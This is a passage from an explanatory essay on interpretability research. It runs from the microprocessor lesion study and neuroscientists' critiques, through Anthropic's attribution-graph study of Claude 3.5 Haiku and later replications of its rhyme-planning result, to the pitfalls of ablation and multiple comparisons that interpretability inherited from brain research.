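| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) Nobody designed any part of the chip for Donkey Kong, though a careless researcher could claim to have found "Donkey Kong transistors" among the 186. These transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and researchers can learn little about what one does from whether a game needs it in its first moments. Jonas and Kording expected that the pattern would not hold for other games.

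They looked for tuning by treating each switch from off to on as a nerve cell's spike and comparing how often a transistor switched with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors strongly preferred a certain brightness, with curves much like those that physiologists draw for cells in the visual cortex. The five transistors they published as examples have no direct connection with brightness. Their activity probably varied with the stage of the game, as did the picture on the screen. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites several studies of artificial networks that cast doubt on tuning for another reason. The sharpness of single neurons' tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and sometimes sharper tuning went with worse performance.

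Analysing the chip's connectivity gave mixed results. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three of the registers into types according to their wiring. Some of the groups had recognisable functions, such as holding a value in time with the chip's clock or controlling the registers' access to a shared line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not explain how it computes.

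Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, a statistical test common in brain research, to infer from activity alone which regions of the chip influence which. Under this test, region X counts as influencing region Y if the past activity of both predicts Y better than Y's past alone. They correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong they also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

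Averaging activity over an area of the chip, roughly as a brain scan does, produced rhythms that differed from region to region and looked much like those of a brain. The chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation, whereas neuroscientists have proposed that brain rhythms help regions communicate.

The last method used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimensionality reduction tries to describe a very large table of activity with a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording arranged the activity in a table *X*, with one entry for each transistor at each moment, and looked for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to it:

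*X* ≈ *WH*

*H* contains six patterns of activity over time, and *W* records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but someone who knew only that the chip has a clock and uses memory would still be far from explaining how it works.

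A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activity from learned parts, though from far more of them. Its results need the same caution, because a pattern can match something real without explaining how the system uses it. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and interpretability researchers choose the size of a dictionary in much the same way.

### Why complete data did not explain the chip

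The simulation depended on the wiring diagram. With the diagram and the rules for a transistor, a computer can predict everything the chip will do, but that prediction doesn't explain how the chip works. Researchers who study language models start in the same position, because they can always run the model to see what it does.

The analyses identified parts that mattered or that changed together, but not what operation those parts carried out. A researcher could know that a game fails without a certain transistor and still not know that the transistor is part of an adder. Jonas and Kording also blamed a poor match between the methods and the chip. Their dimensionality reduction could only add patterns together, whereas transistors, like neurons, combine signals in more complicated ways. None of the methods looked for a hierarchy, although the accepted explanation of the chip is hierarchical.

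They also lacked a theory to guide the search. If they had not known what an adder was, they would have found no reason in the data to look for one. They thought a researcher who knew what an adder was, understood binary numbers well and could control the inputs might well find the adder.

### Replies from neuroscientists and others

The paper divided neuroscientists before publication. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that some of the audience at an MIT workshop said they had had the same idea years before, while others accused the pair of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory largely agreed with them. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", because many programs can run on one chip, whereas in the brain the software is the hardware.

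*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops Sejnowski's point. Engineers deliberately isolate a computer's levels from one another. Transistor designers don't have to think about games, and game programmers don't have to know how transistors work, so there is little reason for a transistor's activity to track anything on the screen. Brains and neural networks, by contrast, learn by many small changes to their parts, and whether a change survives depends on how the whole system performs. Parts shaped this way are more likely to track things in the outside world. If so, the methods that failed on the chip should do better on language models. The essay points to the many interpretable units that researchers have found and used to steer a model's output.

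Jonas and Kording also looked for the games in the chip, although the instructions for Donkey Kong were on the game cartridge and the chip only carried them out. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a program and its architecture to the processor that runs the program. By that comparison, Jonas and Kording studied the counterpart of the architecture, which people design and already understand, while interpretability researchers study the parameters, the counterpart of the program. A reader of the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) made a similar point about lesions. When an ordinary computer simulates a neural network, removing one of the computer's transistors could disturb every artificial neuron, so the proper lesion is to remove an artificial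 neuron.

This explains why nobody should have expected to find Donkey Kong in the transistors, but not why the methods also missed the adders and registers, which were in the chip. Jonas and Kording saw little reason to think that the same methods would be more informative about brains. The main evidence that networks are different is what researchers have found in them. The essay explains the difference by gradual learning, which its author says is a guess.

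Other critics objected to using games to measure the chip's behaviour. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argued that ten seconds of a game nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour. Even a full game with better analysis, they argued, would have told the researchers little, because they would still have had no hypothesis about what the chip needed to do. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does before asking how the chip produces the game. SelfAwarePatterns thought games were the wrong level to test. Because the chip is a general-purpose calculator, the researchers should have tested whether it could still add, compare or store numbers after each lesion.

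Jonas and Kording had partly conceded this. They wrote that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, but that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one part of the brain's abilities. Isolating a behaviour is easier with language models, because a researcher can write a thousand prompts that ask for the larger of two numbers and differ only in the numbers, although the model still has to read and write English to answer them.

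Critics also pointed to what brain research has achieved. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* mentions the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", the vivid experiences that surgeons can provoke with tiny currents, and experiments in which researchers erased particular memories in animals. SelfAwarePatterns added that damage to a specific region of the brain very often causes a specific loss, unlike most damage to the chip. These are successes at locating and controlling brain functions, but Jonas and Kording had asked for an explanation of how the system computes.

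Research on barn owls comes closer to meeting that standard. An owl can locate a mouse in the dark because a sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could use this delay. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of cells, and each cell fires only when both signals arrive together. A longer path from the ear that hears the sound first offsets the delay, so the cell that fires indicates the sound's direction. Experiments on barn owls later confirmed most of this. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and different circuits.

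Krakauer and colleagues use this case to argue for starting with the task. Jeffress had proposed a possible solution before anyone looked for it in the owl's brain, and they doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led to the theory. The success is therefore evidence against Jonas and Kording's pessimism, but it equally supports their complaint about data without theory.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes an experiment that the pair did not try. Researchers could apply signals to a handful of transistors and watch the output, which would soon identify the basic logic gates. They could then do the same with larger groups until they recognised an adder, and use the wiring diagram to fit the pieces together. Vladimirov and colleagues did something comparable in 2018 by stimulating small groups of neurons in young zebrafish to see which others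 responded. The method is harder to apply to a brain because nobody knows where one module ends and the next begins, or whether the brain has such modules at all. The same problem arises with the features of a language model.

### Checking an explanation and finding one

Full access is most valuable once a researcher has an explanation to test. In the process Lindsay calls "experimentally-validated understanding", a researcher analyses the system, forms a hypothesis about how it works and tests it with an experiment. The best experiment is often impossible in an animal but may take an afternoon in a network, where the researcher also can't attribute a failed prediction to a region that nobody recorded. The handmade curve detector in InceptionV1 passed a test of this kind, but Jonas and Kording's lesion study never reached that stage.

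Lindsay therefore thinks artificial networks are a better testing ground for neuroscience than a chip is. They resemble brains more closely, and nobody knows in advance how they work. Not knowing helps, because researchers who already know that a chip contains adders can easily persuade themselves that a method led them to that conclusion. Lindsay also infers from the difficulty of explaining networks that recording technology was never the only bottleneck in neuroscience.

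Access helps less with choosing what to test. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, and removing every pair would have meant about 6.2 million lesions. A set of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 302 digits, so no amount of computing power will let researchers try them all, and they need clever searches or good guesses. The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that neuroscience seems to offer ideal tools for finding circuits in networks, but that several pessimistic results point to "complexity barriers".

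The cognitive scientist Sean Trott considers access to a language model's weights helpful and perhaps necessary, but says researchers still have to measure what the weights do with particular inputs. Krakauer takes a similar view of the worm with 302 neurons, whose behaviour biologists still can't fully explain decades after mapping its connections. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 339*), he compares a connectome to a library, which is useful to people who arrive with a question. The worm is a weaker test than the chip, because its map lacks connection strengths. Interpretability researchers have a far more complete map, but for most of what a language model does they don't yet have a theory as specific as the one Jeffress had for the owl.

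## "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025)

Researchers can look inside a model and form hypotheses from what they find, even without a theory. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers that take this approach. One describes a new tool, and the other, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports what the team found when they used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model.

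### The argument from evolution

The introduction compares training to evolution. Evolution's basic principles are simple, but over billions of years it has produced extremely intricate organisms. The algorithms that train language models are also simple, and people designed them, yet the mechanisms that training produces appear complex. Researchers who know the training algorithm therefore still have to study the model to find out how it works, much as biologists who know the theory of natural selection still have to study the kidney to find out how it functions.

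Lindsey and colleagues expect new tools to drive progress in interpretability, as they often have in biology. They compare their own tools to the microscope, as "Zoom In" did five years earlier. They suggest that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms, and they compare a map of the connections between features to a wiring diagram of the brain. They also warn against taking the comparison with cells too far, because researchers' idea of a feature is still vague and changes as the tools improve.

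Researchers from five organisations restated the argument later that year in a review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In its opening part, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that understanding a system whose mechanisms nobody programmed is closer to natural science than to engineering. They expect to need several kinds of explanation, just as biologists need both molecular biology and ecology. The analogy can also support studying a model's behaviour rather than its internals. Classical genetics and the theory of evolution both came from observing external traits, and researchers have learned much of what they know about language models by studying their behaviour.

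### How the method works

A language model such as Claude has two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The other layers, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), contain the neurons and process the information at each position. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, explains how the team replaced the MLP neurons with features.

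They did this by training an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can take over part of the model's computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. For layer *l*, where *x* is the residual stream, *a* the feature strengths and *ŷ* the predicted output:

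*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁,ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂,ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗ,ₗ *a*ₗ

Training sets the numbers in *E* and *D*, and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises prediction errors and the use of many features at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

Substituting the features for the neurons gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. The team measured the match on a smaller research model with 18 layers. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or easily.

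To study a particular prompt, the team therefore corrected the copy in two ways. They added error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and position. They also fixed the attention patterns, so that each word drew on the others as it did in the original model's run. These corrections force the copy to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. The error nodes show how much the features miss, but nobody can interpret them. With attention fixed, researchers can see what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

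Fixing the attention patterns makes it simple to calculate how strongly one feature directly affects another. The effect is *A* = *a* × *w*, where *a* is the activation of the first feature and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. The direct effects on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows running from the words of the prompt through features to the possible next words. Other arrows come from the error nodes.

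The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the parts that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. The researchers label the features by reading passages that activate them, then group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes". The finished diagram, with its few labelled boxes, is therefore a handmade summary of a pruned graph, and that graph describes an approximate copy of the model rather than the model itself.

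Lindsey and colleagues treat these diagrams as hypotheses and test them on the original model by suppressing or boosting groups of features. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels and groups to fit the results. Some of the agreement between the diagrams and the experiments is still automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

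### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The attribution graph suggested that the model had memorised the answer and also worked it out by first identifying the state as Texas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together these activated features that promote the word "Austin". Other connections ran directly from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Systems biologists call an arrangement in which a direct and an indirect route have the same effect a coherent feedforward loop, and it is common in living things.

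The team then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something else.

In a more demanding test, the team replaced the intermediate step. They took features for California from a prompt about Oakland and put them into the Dallas prompt in place of the Texas features, and Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, since the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swaps needed a stronger injection when the new features stood for a place other than a US state. The experiment shows that Claude can find a capital from its internal representation of a state, but not how much of its ordinary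 answer comes from this route and how much from the memorised link.

### The planned rhyme

Another case study concerns a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected to find that Claude, which produces one word at a time, improvised most of the line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

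The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated them. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons such as "like a", which set up the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude ended the line with "habit" and used different words leading up to it.

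To find out where the features mattered, the team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" at one position at a time. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and 70% of the time the line ended with the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, for example, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

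The 70% figure measures how often an injected plan works. It is less clear how often Claude makes its own plans. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, their dictionary may have lacked the relevant features, or Claude may not have planned the lines.

### The case for selected examples

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they present are successes, and they acknowledge that these are a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools, and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They offer the cases as "existence proofs" that particular mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect, but can't guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere. They also consider qualitative investigations like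 these the best way to judge a method, just as people can judge a microscope by what they discover with it.

Two members of the team, Olah and Jermyn, had defended this way of working in March 2024 in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They pointed out that young sciences are often qualitative. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research. A single number also leaves out most of what is going on. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet, for example, have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Researchers in a new field don't yet know which numbers to trust, as those in an established field do, so they may very carefully measure something that doesn't track what they care about. This had happened to Anthropic's own team when the statistics for a new way of training dictionaries looked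 promising, and the team discovered that they were misleading only by inspecting the features.

Statistics are most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses, but interpretability researchers often don't know which hypotheses to consider. Olah and Jermyn compare these researchers to a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would not have thought of nuclear physics.

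Claude's method of addition shows why a researcher might want to examine a model before guessing how it works. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that one group of features estimated the answer roughly while another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of scientific references, where researchers probably wouldn't have thought to probe for it. In one example, Claude apparently predicted a paper's publication year, 1995, by adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the team swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

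However, selected successes can't show how often a mechanism operates. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the evidence for planned rhymes came from a few persuasive examples in one closed model, and that nobody else could reproduce it. Existence proofs also don't support Lindsey and colleagues' claim that Claude "routinely" uses several internal reasoning steps. For safety, finding a hidden goal in a model even once would be important, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has none when the method works on a quarter of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues accept this, and warn that their method could very well miss the computation that matters.

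Olah and Jermyn had answered part of the objection in advance. They thought that some patterns, which have what they called "the signal of structure", are too intricate to have been produced by chance or by the instrument. Hooke's drawings of cells would show something real even if he had left hundreds of dull specimens unreported. But the argument works only if the structure has no other source. For example, some methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that a network relies on give striking results that mostly reflect the picture itself.

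Attribution graphs are open to the same doubt, because their structure comes partly from the dictionary, the pruning and the people who group the features, and some interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for random networks. The interventions are therefore the best support for the Dallas and "rabbit" cases, since they changed what the original model wrote. They are good evidence that the mechanisms exist, but researchers needed to test many more prompts and models to learn how common those mechanisms are.

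### Repeating the work on open models

That became easier in May 2025, when Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of models that anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Goodfire wrote their own versions. According to the joint review, these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, and people had made over 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. The models studied were small, though, and their mechanisms were often less interesting than Claude's.

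The replications also exposed weaknesses in the method. Error nodes were often so numerous that researchers could not trace the important circuits. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. And transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of digits. The addition features that Anthropic's team found may therefore be fragments of a smooth geometric structure.

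Anthropic's own team worked on some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns, which the original method had held fixed. The team's publications page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, also lists a note from that month on how transcoders can fail by reproducing a model's outputs through mechanisms different from the model's own.

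A dictionary can also go out of date when its model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model and kept the old dictionary. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output runs through features rather than error nodes, typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about neighbouring facts.

Other researchers have questioned whether the dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits with ordinary neurons. They found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds that many transcoder features track a single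 neuron. Both results fit Cammarata's view that the field gave up on neurons too early, and they suggest that some of the "cells" in the 2025 comparison may be neurons.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

The "rabbit" result has had the most outside testing. Maar and colleagues studied 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". Adding this difference to the activations at the last word of the first line changed the second line's rhyme in every model, and could also change the words leading up to it. After a line ending in "wing", one model switched from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Adding the difference at the line break, where Claude's plan had appeared, had a marked effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

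Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. Altering a model's activations at the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second, but this could happen without planning if the model attends to the first line only when producing the rhyming word. To test this, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the line again. All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely.

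Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition and get a less favourable result. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the planned word and to write a context that suits it. They found simple plans in the Qwen-3 family. For example, a model has to anticipate "accountant" to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a". The 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably and had features for the coming word. Switching these features off made it worse at choosing "an".

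With couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger models towards a new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the best model rhymed about 60% of the time unaided. But the line written under steering did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original line did. These models usually began the second line with little planning, then attended back to the first line near the end to retrieve the sound. Anthropic's team had expected Claude to improvise in a similar way. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" in "in the night".

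A model can also hold information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes that could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines used the other poem's rhyme, and five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost no new lines used it. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

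*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) came closest to repeating Anthropic's experiment, using models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 lines from one model, but did not change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin also replaced a model's whole state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was altered.

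Jacopin does not consider this a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger and the two studies used different search methods to find their features. But the original paper gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, which makes its work hard to repeat. The best steering strength varied 25-fold across Jacopin's setups.

None of these studies tested Claude, so they don't refute the existence proof, but they do show that generalising from it would be a mistake. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. Most of the tests also concern the sound of a rhyme, whereas the features in Claude represented particular words.

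### Automating the reading

Reading one attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours, which is a practical reason the 2025 paper has so few cases. Several groups have tried to automate the grouping of features. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Birardi and Paulo group features by their responses to related prompts written by a language model. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu give a language model short descriptions of the features and ask it to sort them, which costs about five cents for a small graph. Other language models rated these groups about as easy to interpret as groups made by people.

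Patel and colleagues used this method to find out how common the Dallas mechanism is in Gemma 2 2B. They wrote 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The automated reader found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97 questions and missed features that were present in two more. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. A single case study can't provide a rate like this, although this one comes from a much smaller model than Claude and from questions chosen to need two steps.

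Anthropic's researchers also tried a search without a particular mechanism in mind. They made 1,000 graphs from snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting each was, and reviewed ten themselves, two of which seemed interesting. In one, the model continued a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture the known structure, so this method would probably have missed the two routes that the researchers found by hand in 36 + 59.

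## False findings inherited from brain research: lesions, localisation and the dead salmon

The best evidence for the mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from interventions. Neurologists had long reasoned similarly from brain lesions. Brain researchers have since learned how easily this reasoning goes wrong, often after publishing mistaken findings. Several critics now argue that interpretability researchers borrowed neuroscience's experiments without the controls that neuroscientists later added.

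### What removing or restoring a part can show

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) notes that ablation resembles standard methods in neuroscience, and cites a 2020 proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability.

If a model stops giving the right answer when researchers switch off a layer, the answer depended on that layer, at least for the prompts they tried. The layer did not necessarily contain the answer, just as the "Donkey Kong transistors" in the microprocessor experiment did not contain the game. If the model still answers correctly, the layer may have been idle, or another part may have done the same job.

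The result also depends on what the researchers put in place of the missing activations. Zeros are the simplest choice, but later layers may never have received zeros during training, so the model may fail because those layers get unfamiliar input rather than because it lacks information. McGrath and colleagues instead used activations from other prompts, which are more realistic but give noisy results, so they averaged over 15 prompts.

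Activation patching can reverse the experiment by restoring a part instead of removing it. Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing in 2022 to find where language models hold facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but at one word and a few neighbouring layers they copy in the activations from the original run. The tracing effect is the probability they recover:

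effect = *p*(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − *p*(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect shows that the restored activations, together with the rest of the prompt, carry enough information to bring back the answer. Earlier layers may have supplied that information, so the effect does not show that the weights at the restored layers store the fact.

### Networks that compensate

McGrath and colleagues found that ablation can badly understate what a layer does. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they measured how strongly its output pushed the model towards its most likely next word, which they call the direct effect. They then ablated the layer, recomputed the later layers and measured how much support for that word fell, which they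 call the total effect.

The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these reactions were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

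Ablation can mislead when one layer compensates for the loss of another. Suppose layer A adds 5 points to the right answer, and layer B adds 5 only when A's contribution is missing. The score is 5 with or without A, so a researcher who ablated A would conclude that it does nothing. Now suppose instead that B always subtracts whatever A adds. The score is 0 with or without A, and the researcher would draw the same conclusion even though the mechanism is completely different. Compensation in the Chinchilla model was only partial, so ablation still had some measurable effect, but McGrath and colleagues warn that the model is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important parts.

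Wang and colleagues had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small in 2022. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so the effect must have another cause in that model. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network and so favour redundancy, but they call this conjecture.

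*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports Rushing and Nanda's 2024 finding that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another. Researchers therefore can't correct their ablation results by scaling them up by a fixed amount.

Neuroscientists have found the opposite error in songbird experiments. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the experiment exaggerates the region's role. A finch needs time to recover, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, without changes to its weights. In both cases, the experiment measures the combined effect of losing the part and of the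 rest of the system reacting to the loss.

### Facts that can be edited in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues also used causal tracing to decide where to edit a model. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they chose layer 6 based on average tracing results. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

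Hase and colleagues checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of them well away from layer 6, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 did not work best for the facts traced to that layer, although it should have if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative there, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

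ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much more variation was therefore left to explain, but tracing still explained at most an additional 3.2 percentage points.

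They suggest that a model builds up information about a fact over many layers, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, tracing might correctly show where information passes through the model and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

Interpretability researchers have often supported a claim about location by editing the part of the model they had identified and showing that the behaviour changed. This check is informative only if they also try the same edit elsewhere and find that it works less well. An editing method searches for whatever change produces the desired answer, so it can succeed in a place that had little to do with the original answer.

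Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue instead that researchers had located the MLP layers without spelling out, step by step, what those layers do to produce an answer. A fuller account, they argue, might have let the researchers predict the editing results correctly.

### The salmon in the scanner

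In 2009 the psychologists Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* reports that a standard analysis compared the periods with photographs to the periods of rest and found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

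The cause was the number of tests. A typical functional MRI scan is divided into about 130,000 small blocks called voxels, and the software tests each one separately. The salmon study used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response would pass about once in a thousand tests. Across 130,000 voxels, that is about 130 false positives. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no active voxels remained, even with much looser thresholds.

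The corrections were already available in all the major software packages, but many researchers did not use them. In the five journals that Bennett and colleagues checked for 2008, 347 of 490 studies (about 71%) had applied a correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had used one. Science News' *Trawling the brain* quotes the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher calling it a "dirty little secret" that many published findings in the field were unlikely to replicate. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

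### Ten thousand features and one question

The same arithmetic applies to a dictionary of features. Suppose researchers want to know which of 10,000 features respond to lying. They compare each feature's activation on true and false statements, and accept any difference with *p* < 0.001. Suppose 50 features really respond to lying and the test finds 40 of them. About 10 of the other 9,950 will pass by chance, so the researchers will report 50 features, a fifth of which have nothing to do with lying. With the usual threshold of 0.05, about 500 irrelevant features would pass. In a dictionary of 30 million features, the size of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even a threshold of 0.001 would let through about 30,000.

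The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the threshold for each feature becomes 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. This is safe but will miss some of the 50 real features. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, one of the two in the salmon study, limits the expected share of false findings instead. Researchers sort the features by *p*-value, from smallest to largest, and find the largest *k* for which

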